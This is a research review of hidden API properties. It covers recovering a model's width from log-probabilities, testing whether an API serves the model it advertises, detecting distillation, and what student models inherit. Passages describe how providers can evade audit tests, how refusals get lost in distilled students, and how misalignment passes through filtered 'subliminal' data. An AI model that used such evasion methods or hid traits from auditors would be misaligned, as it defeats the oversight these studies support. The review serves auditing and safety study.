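They defended publishing on the grounds that the flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that malicious people would probably find it too. Finlayson and colleagues discovered it independently, which makes that argument fairly convincing. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and a team without such connections could not count on getting permission to do the same. This is part of the case for a safe harbour (a promise not to punish good-faith research).

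Both companies limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities together. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* worked out that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer altered the log-probabilities the API reported. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user noted that the API now returned the top 20 tokens instead of the top five. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered logit bias.

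The change made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. Even without log-probabilities, an outsider can learn about a token's logit from how much bias it takes to make the model choose that token. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 before the change. Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing logit bias would stop the attack but make the API much less useful.

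Carlini and colleagues also considered adding noise to the logits. Khilar's toy experiments suggest that this protects the matrix much better than the width. Khilar still recovered the correct width when the noise was as large as the logits, while the error in the matrix grew in proportion to the noise. Carlini's group also proposed adding fake dimensions to a finished model, and made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. For an auditor, this may be the worst defence, since the measurement would still seem to work but would give the wrong width.

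### What researchers lost

The fix also broke some legitimate uses. The user who worked out OpenAI's change had been using large logit biases to get log-probabilities for a few chosen tokens from the API. An auditor might do the same with "yes" and "no" to compute the measure that Chlenski and colleagues used to compare models. After March 2024, this worked only if both tokens were among the 20 most likely. But people who had never used logit bias benefited, because they could now see 20 log-probabilities instead of five.

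Outsiders lost far more when OpenAI moved to models that reason before answering. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer reported losing log-probabilities after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The developer had used them to judge how far to trust a system that answers questions from documents. Another user replied that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had offered them since the first, o1-preview. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists both log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models.

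Support for log-probabilities has been erratic even with reasoning switched off. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.2 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives produced a server error. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol returns no log-probabilities because, like GPT-6 Astra, it cannot run without reasoning.

Carlini and colleagues state that the companies made the 2024 changes in response to their attack. But no similar evidence links their work to the absence of log-probabilities from reasoning models, and OpenAI gives no reason for it in its developer guide.

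The public learned a modest amount from the episode: the widths of three old models, an uncertain guess about a fourth, and good evidence that a few minor API options can expose weights that a company believes are hidden. Outsiders lost fairly little in exchange through the 2024 fix. The later loss of log-probabilities is much worse for auditors. If companies justify it as protection against extraction, the last-layer attack is weak support, because separating logit bias from the reported log-probabilities had already made the attack much harder.

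### What the answers still give away

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tried to recover the width without logit bias, using only the log-probability of the token the model chose at each step. They used strange prompts that almost any token might follow, and sampled each prompt up to a million times. Eventually many of the same tokens appear under thousands of different prompts, and their log-probabilities fill a table like the one above. The rank argument then applies as before.

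On 32 open-weight models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12 models. For some models in the Llama, Granite and Qwen families, the error was 49% to 64%, perhaps because even this many samples were too few.

A typical run used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Even to get within 30% of the true width, Ellis and colleagues needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as a 2024 method that used logit bias. A company that wanted to keep its model's width secret could reasonably consider the restrictions a success.

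Outsiders can also use response times to estimate a model's size. When a prompt is very long, the delay before the first token depends mainly on the prompt's length and the model's width and depth (its number of layers). Ellis and colleagues measured this delay on models of known size and used it to estimate the depth and parameter count of others. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates were off by about 53% on average, given an accurate width. They tested only open-weight models that they served themselves. A commercial service would presumably be harder to measure, because its hardware is unknown and other customers' traffic affects the delay.

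Log-probabilities can also reveal information about the input. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a full list of them determines the final hidden state, up to the same kind of unknown linear transformation as before. A full list is no longer easy to get, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20, which Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return, could often be used to predict details of the input that the question was not about. These predictions were more accurate than chance but less accurate than with more scores. This is a better reason to be cautious about sharing log-probabilities than the risk of revealing a model's width, at least where the input contains something the user is not supposed to see.

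Of these methods, only the timing one works on a model that returns no log-probabilities, and it relies on an estimate of the width. But Ellis and colleagues also describe a method, published by Li in 2026, that needs only the model's text output. The researcher asks the model many obscure factual questions that can't be answered by reasoning. A model has to store such facts in its parameters, so the share it gets right gives a rough estimate of its parameter count, once the researcher has calibrated the test on open-weight models of known size.

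## Testing which model an API really serves

Customers of an API usually can't tell which model has answered them. A provider can save money on every request by advertising one model and running a cheaper one, and the answers may still look fine. Customers can expose the substitution by comparing many answers. A company can use similar comparisons to gather evidence that a rival has trained on its model's answers.

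### Model Equality Testing

Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and some alter the model to cut costs. They may quantise it, for instance, which means storing its weights less precisely. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer could detect such changes.

The customer sends the same prompts to the provider's endpoint (one model as offered by one provider) and to a trusted reference, such as a computer running Meta's published weights. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from both, because a model that samples its words rarely gives the same answer twice, so one answer from each isn't enough to compare them. The customer then needs a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution.

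Gao and colleagues score a pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The test statistic is then

(average match among reference answers) + (average match among provider's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets)

If the same model wrote both sets, an answer matches the other set as well as its own, and the statistic is close to zero. If, for example, the average match is 12 within one set, 14 within the other and 9 between them, the statistic is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. To judge whether 8 could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle all the answers into two new sets, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. If very few shuffles give 8 or more, the two models probably differ.

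With an average of ten answers to each of about 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantised or otherwise altered model, when set to wrongly flag an unaltered model 5% of the time. It detected every swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights, when fewer than one false alarm would be expected. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

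A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why, since a software bug or an undisclosed setting can have the same effect as a cheaper model. The difference may also not matter much to the customer. On a coding benchmark, the size of the test statistic explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints.

### How a provider could pass

Gao and colleagues assumed that providers would not try to beat the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, dropped that assumption and looked for ways around each of the common checks:

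| Check | Access the customer needs | How a provider could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | Text | Quantise the model; the classifier then does no better than a coin toss |
| Ask the model its name | Text | Add a hidden instruction to give another name |
| Model Equality Testing | Text and a trusted reference | Send only a fifth of requests to a quantised version; the test then flags the provider about as rarely as an honest one |
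| Run a standard benchmark | Text | Recognise the benchmark's questions and send those to the real model |
| Compare log-probabilities | Log-probabilities and a copy of the weights | Stop returning log-probabilities |
| Trusted hardware, which certifies what software it is running | The provider's cooperation | Decline to install it |

Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities were the strongest software check, though the values varied a little with the hardware. Trusted hardware gives the strongest guarantee overall. In their trial it reduced tokens served per second by less than 3% under heavy load, so expense is a weak reason to refuse it.

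Newer tests catch subtler cheating. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, used a few hundred queries to detect when 10% of requests were going to a substitute model, and stayed within their false-alarm limit at all 26 ordinary honest endpoints they tested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of rerouted requests from text alone. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions tested and rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints.

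Providers can adapt to these tests. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes tuning a weak model to pass as a strong one on such tests, including Model Equality Testing. A provider can also try to detect the test questions. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, built a simple classifier that recognised 98% of test questions of several common types and mistook 1% of real requests for tests. It recognised no *KBF* questions until it had seen an example, and 40% of them after that.

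### Resold access to closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run a copy of GPT-5 or Gemini, so a test has to use the company's own API as the reference. The customers who most need to check often can't use that API. They buy from proxy services, which resell access to people the company doesn't serve, or sell it for less than the company charges.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of chosen questions and matches the answers to a library of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Two sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model.

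Some mismatches don't look like fraud, because the endpoint matched a more expensive model than the one advertised. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues tested the detection methods on endpoints they set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with no substitution and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

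A service can pass the matching test and still be unreliable. The Gemini 2.5 Flash sold by all three services matched the real one, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Safety results also differed. With one method of getting around the model's safeguards, the official version had a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the resold versions about 0.67, so a researcher who used a proxy service would have underestimated the danger.

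A seller can also switch models partway through a conversation. Each request includes the whole conversation so far, so later turns cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%. The substitute also picks up the style of the earlier answers, which makes it harder to detect. A text classifier identified DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 97% of the time in its own conversations, but only 72% of the time when it took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

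Long conversations cause false alarms too. When the reference answers came from fresh conversations, Model Equality Testing rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. To avoid this, Tian sends the same conversation to the official API several times and checks whether the seller's reply stands out from the official ones. After four replies, this caught 81% of the dishonest sessions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the honest ones. It cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. However, the customer needs official access, and many people use proxy services because they don't have it.

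### Signatures in the outputs

The statistical tests need many answers, but one full list of log-probabilities can be enough to identify a model. As the last section explained, a model's logits lie on an ellipsoid determined by its final layer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes using this ellipsoid as a signature. In tests on open-weight models, each list of log-probabilities was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipsoid than to any other model's. The method also distinguished a finished model from its second-to-last training checkpoint.

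Forging the signature means producing a list that lies on the ellipsoid without having the weights. The only known way is to recover the ellipsoid from the model's answers first. For gpt-3.5-turbo, collecting enough answers would have cost about $150,000 at 2025 prices. The computation for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, by a rough extrapolation. (The simpler signature from the rank argument is easy to forge.)

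Checking a signature requires knowing the ellipsoid, which the owner of a closed model keeps secret. The paper therefore describes a hypothetical law requiring companies to deposit it with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the company denied that its model had produced it, the third party could determine who was right. This would work only if the user had received log-probabilities along with the text, and few companies return them.

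In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) identify a model using only the order of its most likely tokens. They proved that constructing another final layer that allows the same set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Whether somebody could fake a single ranking is still unknown. The method is hard to use in practice because telling Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version required the top 2,481 tokens, and OpenAI's API returns at most 20.

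A provider can erase either signature by altering the weights slightly, and one training step is enough to change the rankings. A signature could therefore show whether a leaked weights file is genuine, but it can't expose a student, because a student has its own final layer.

### Models that give another model's name

People often suspect distillation because a model calls itself Claude or ChatGPT. Such misidentification is common. Of 41 models in *Just Ask* (2026), 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), the models that misidentified their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Tian found that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

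Distillation could cause a model to identify itself as another model, because a teacher's answers sometimes contain its name. But the web also contains many ChatGPT transcripts, and a model trained on them may learn that "ChatGPT" is the usual answer when somebody asks an AI assistant who it is. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation after its Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI had created it. A developer may also have used a public dataset that somebody else built with ChatGPT. Sometimes a hidden instruction supplies the name. The name could even be correct, because a company can forward its customers' requests to another developer's model without telling them.

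Models sometimes misidentify themselves in ways that copying is unlikely to explain. For example, GPT-4 has identified itself as GPT-3. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that the latest Claude and OpenAI models can identify their family but not their version, unless the system prompt states it.

Li and colleagues found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models. They concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than copying, because the confused models' outputs were statistically unlike those of the models they named. This difference is good evidence against a rebranded copy but weaker evidence against distillation, because a student that learned only partly from another model can still write quite differently.

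A wrong name is therefore some evidence of distillation, but not much. Suppose that 60% of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 20% of other models do too (invented figures). Seeing a model do this would triple the odds that it was distilled from Claude, raising a probability of 25% to 50%. A correct name doesn't rule out distillation either, because a developer can train a model to stop giving the wrong one. Moonshot's Kimi had a reputation for introducing itself as Claude, but it had stopped by July 2026, according to RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026).

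### Finding the teacher

A company's logs show who sent its model a great many queries, but not what the sender did with the answers. For that, somebody has to examine the suspected student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each possible teacher and measure how surprising each version finds them. The surprise ℓ is the average of −log p over the tokens of an answer, where p is the probability the version gives to each token. A teacher's score is

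ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(later version)

averaged over its answers. Suppose that teacher A's answers have a surprise of 1.20 for the earlier version and 0.90 for the later one, while teacher B's have 0.80 and 0.75 (invented figures). The later version finds B's answers less surprising, but so did the earlier one, perhaps because B writes simply. A's score is 0.30 and B's is 0.05, so A is the likelier teacher.

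The method picked the right teacher for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained and for seven public models whose known teacher was DeepSeek-R1. In another experiment, the signal appeared after training on just 32 examples.

Deciding whether a model had any teacher at all is harder. The test names a teacher only if the best candidate beats the second-best by more than a threshold, which Rawat and colleagues set using students with known teachers. When those students included others of the same teacher, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and had no false positives. It missed six of the seven students of Llama 3.3, a teacher whose answers contain no reasoning traces and left a fainter mark. When the threshold came only from students of other teachers, and the true teacher was not among the candidates, the test named a wrong one in 5 of 19 cases, which is far too often to support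 a public accusation.

A student's developer could evade the test by giving the teacher unusual instructions about format. For one teacher, this cut correct identification from 100% to 50%, though showing the candidate teachers samples of the student's writing raised it to 75%. The auditor also needs the probabilities that both versions of the suspect model assign to a text, which in practice requires open weights or the developer's help. Outsiders can therefore test the models that DeepSeek and Alibaba have published, but they can't check whether Claude or GPT-6 learned from someone else's model.

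Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, tried the method on some disputed cases. Among the candidate teachers, DeepSeek-R1 was clearly the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The timing fits, since R1 came out between QwQ's preview and final versions. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The researchers call these findings preliminary because real developers may use several teachers, and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

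Other methods need different access. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) requires the student's weights but not the teacher's. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) can work from answers alone, by training a surrogate of each model and comparing the surrogates' internal workings. The teacher's owner can also plant a signal in advance. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adjust the teacher's word choices so that any student learns a detectable pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) used a similar signal and detected 45% of students at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, in a setting where an older method detected 1.3%.

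Companies that hide their models' reasoning traces have an advantage in such disputes. When Rawat and colleagues removed the traces from R1's answers and kept only the conclusions, the method no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the models trained on its output. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own models' full traces and could run the test on an open-weight model they suspected of copying theirs, but an outsider checking their accusation would have only summaries of the traces.

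## Experiments on what a student model takes from its teacher

Evidence that one model learned from another doesn't show what it learned. To study this, researchers have trained their own students on data they chose, then compared each student with its teacher and with the model it started from. Early results suggested that students learn little more than the teacher's writing style. Later experiments found that students can make large gains in skill, mainly in mathematics, and sometimes acquire tendencies that nobody could find in the training data.

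### Style without knowledge

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models (trained them further) on ChatGPT's answers. Some seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT, and the developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims by training their own student models. They gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online, including about 50,000 long dialogues, and trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

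About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Tests with right and wrong answers gave a very different picture. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31 and the students scored as follows:

| Training data from ChatGPT | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
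|---|---|---|
| None (Meta's LLaMA as released) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on broad conversations made the students worse at this test than the models they started from. It didn't help with coding or academic subjects either.

The crowd workers missed this because the students had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked about a machine-learning algorithm, one student gave an answer that was laid out just like ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. An auditor who accepted a surrogate because it sounded like the original would make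 the same mistake as the crowd workers.

Gudibande and colleagues think that a language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. They think fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to use that knowledge. Their ChatGPT data was about a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data. Consistent with this, starting from a larger model improved the students far more than adding ChatGPT data did.

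The "false promise" in the paper's title applies to copying all of a model's abilities at once. Training on the 6,000 targeted examples closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, so copying one narrow ability was already fairly practical in 2023. The researchers acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and training on it.

### Reasoning traces

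Student models in 2023 learned mostly from finished answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces, along with six smaller student models. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the student models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and a student model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%.

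In the same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed that a student could make a large part of this gain with far less data. They collected 59,000 questions, had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The table compares their student with others, using AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions at PhD level:

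| Model | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1 (32 billion parameters) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Sky-T1 (32 billion) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| Bespoke (32 billion) | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (32 billion) | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
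| R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between s1 and Sky-T1 is two problems and means little. The rise from 26.7% to 50.0% is seven problems. The student solved two more problems when Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop thinking.

Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer, so the student seems to have learned a way of working, such as continuing for longer and checking its steps, more than correct solutions. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random, or for length or variety alone, gave much worse results on AIME than training on the chosen 1,000, while training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement over the chosen set.

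These results fit Gudibande and colleagues' explanation better than they first appear to. Qwen2.5 could already solve some competition problems, and the traces helped it use that ability. Its gains on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge, were smaller. DeepSeek's smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME (28.9% against 9.3%) but well below it on GPQA (33.8% against 49.9%) and on a coding test. The open models of 2025 were also much stronger than LLaMA, so the traces can't account for all of the difference between the two periods.

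A model can learn to reason without a teacher's traces. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, giving it problems with checkable answers and strengthening whatever led to correct ones. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained the same way for more than 10,000 steps reached only 47.0%, compared with 72.6% for the student of the same size. For a small model, copying a strong teacher took less compute and worked better. DeepSeek added that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

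### What distillation is worth to a developer

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI used DeepSeek's Qwen students to estimate how much pre-training compute distillation saves. It estimated that distillation cut the compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and the compute needed for a given score on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than a hundredfold. The distillation used only about 4 billion tokens of training data.

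Epoch AI points out that such a big difference between two tests makes either figure a poor guide to general ability. It looked for broader evidence and found little. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. However, the small models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold, which was roughly the gap in compute between leading American companies and their Chinese rivals.

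DeepSeek's students were fine-tuned on text generated by R1, according to DeepSeek's own paper and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). A footnote in Epoch AI's article says instead that they learned from R1's full probabilities. The difference matters because customers can get text, so anyone who could obtain a model's traces through an API could have trained students the same way.

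Students can also learn from a teacher during pre-training, when they need far more data. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), this produced better models than ordinary pre-training in Google's Gemma and Gemini families and several others, but worse ones in a 2024 study. An outsider would struggle to collect enough of the teacher's outputs to do this.

All the measurements of reasoning students were made when developers used less reinforcement learning than they do now. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that most real progress now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and that another model's answers are no substitute for those attempts. Those answers can help a model get started on problems it would otherwise always fail. But a developer can also sample many attempts from its own model and train on the best,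 though this takes some extra compute.

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that distillation accounts for a shrinking share of a model's final performance. Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo, expects it to help most when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as advanced physics. An earlier essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also describes the benefits as "very jagged".

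The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, either. Lambert reports that OpenThoughts and Olmo, two of the leading projects that publish their reasoning data, have both found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. A smaller model often works better. If that holds for companies too, a developer cut off from Claude and GPT might lose less than expected, because it could use an open-weight model as its teacher instead.

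CNAS draws a different conclusion from the growth of reinforcement learning. It argues that a model first trained on a teacher's solutions can solve more of the practice problems, so it learns from harder ones, and the advantage compounds. Lambert doubts that having the stronger model grade the student's attempts helps much, because such grading is messy and calling the strongest models that often would cost too much.

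DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters favours CNAS's view for small models and the reinforcement learning of early 2025, but we can't infer from it how much a leading Chinese developer gains from distillation now. CNAS says that measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

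### Dangerous skills from harmless answers

A company's safeguards mostly judge one request and one answer at a time. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, asked whether answers that are harmless on their own could still make another model more dangerous. They fine-tuned open-weight models on harmless answers from commercial models with safeguards, and then tested the students on eight tasks involving chemical weapons. They measured

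(student's score − original open model's score) / (unrestricted commercial model's score − original open model's score)

which is the share of the gap that the training closed. It was about 40%. The share grew with the strength of the teacher and the amount of data. Training on directly harmful material worked better still, so the teacher's safeguards did reduce the danger, though they did not remove it.

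The 40% figure measures the quality of written answers, as graded by a language model. The grader's preferences matched those of human experts in 88% of comparisons, but it marked answers down for only about half of the errors the researchers had planted. One error can ruin the whole procedure in this kind of chemistry, so the result does not mean that someone using the answers would be 40% of the way to a working weapon.

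Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, based on the company's own research, that a student model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance at nearly everything and which a student acquires when it learns to reason from Claude.

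There is much better evidence that closely related harmless data can pass on a dangerous skill than that almost any data can. Anthropic gives no figures for the broader claim. In the published experiment, Kaunismaa and colleagues, four of whom worked at Anthropic, found that harmless data from general science or engineering gave much less uplift than data close to the dangerous subject. The broader claim could still be true, since the campaigns that Anthropic describes collected far more data than the experiment used, and part of it was reasoning traces.

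### Whether safeguards transfer

Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to a student. This is true of account checks and filters, which run on the company's servers and aren't part of the model's weights. Filters can block most unsafe answers. In tests reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of questions about sensitive subjects without DeepSeek's filter and 8.5% with it. When the testers added instructions meant to get round the model's safety training, the figures were 85.9% and 4.3%. Somebody who downloads R1, or trains a student on its answers, gets no filter unless they add one.

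Refusals, however, are part of how a model answers, so a student can learn them if its training data contains them. In the 2023 experiments, Gudibande and colleagues found that the more ChatGPT text a student had trained on, the less toxic its output became. It had learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. A developer who collects only solutions to maths and coding problems gives the student no refusals to learn from. That may be why distillation sometimes passes on a skill without the caution, as with the copies of a medical model mentioned earlier.

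A student may also answer dangerous questions because somebody has removed the refusals from the model it started from. Kaunismaa and colleagues, for example, began with versions of open-weight models that other people had altered to never refuse. Their results are therefore informative about skill but can't show whether distillation weakens refusals. People can make the same alteration to any open-weight model, whether or not it has been trained on a teacher's outputs.

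In other cases a developer has never given the student model safety training. DeepSeek put R1 through a late round of reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers, using a grader it had trained on 106,000 labelled examples. R1's six student models went through no reinforcement learning, so any caution they have must come from the Qwen and Llama models they started from or from R1's sample answers.

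Testing the same model before and after distillation would separate these explanations. If it refused dangerous requests before but not after, the fine-tuning weakened its refusals. If it already answered them, distillation didn't weaken its refusals, though it may have made the answers more competent. This matters for policy because a developer can fix missing refusals with its own safety training, while a skill is much harder to take back once people have downloaded the weights.

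### Traits passed through unrelated data

Filtering the training data can fail to control what a student learns from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than before.

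The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the data was code or mathematical reasoning. In one experiment, training on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned, meaning that it tended to give harmful answers its developers didn't want. The researchers kept only the teacher's reasoning traces that were correct and looked harmless, but the student still became misaligned. Neither people nor language models could reliably find the trait by examining the data.

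The trait usually passed from teacher to student only when both had been trained from the same base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to one based on Qwen2.5. The trait also passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in both directions, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem. If teacher and student start with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. An invented model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose that its answer to a question about numbers is u + v and that its liking for owls is u:

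| Model | u | v | Number answer (u + v) | Liking for owls (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, altered to like owls | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Student, after training on the number answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The training adjusts both weights equally because each contributes equally to the number answer. This raises the liking for owls as a side effect. In a different base model, where the liking for owls was u − v, the same training would leave it at zero.

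Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier. Their student learned to classify handwritten digits even though its training included no handwritten digits and none of the teacher's scores for digits. Hinton and colleagues had already shown that a student can recognise handwritten 3s without having seen one.

*Nature* published this work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that they mostly tested simple traits, such as a favourite animal, and that they don't know how the transmission works in large models.

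Two months later, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, a common and cheap method, leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α / r) · B · A

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

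How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The 50% figure came from tests that used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt, the student mentioned wolves only 13% of the time.

This is consistent with the theorem, which covers a single small step and doesn't guarantee that a trait will still be visible after thousands of them. But it makes the effect look less threatening for developers who train all of a student's weights. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remain harder to judge, because researchers fine-tuned those models through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method.

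The dependence on a shared base model is mostly a disadvantage for auditors. Outsiders rarely have a commercial system's base model, so they have to train a surrogate from a different one. If the original has a hidden tendency that shows only in certain situations, the surrogate probably won't pick it up from answers about other things. A surrogate that behaves well is therefore weak evidence that the original does, unless the surrogate's training included situations in which the tendency would show. The surrogate may also inherit faults from its own base model, so the auditor should test that model before training it.

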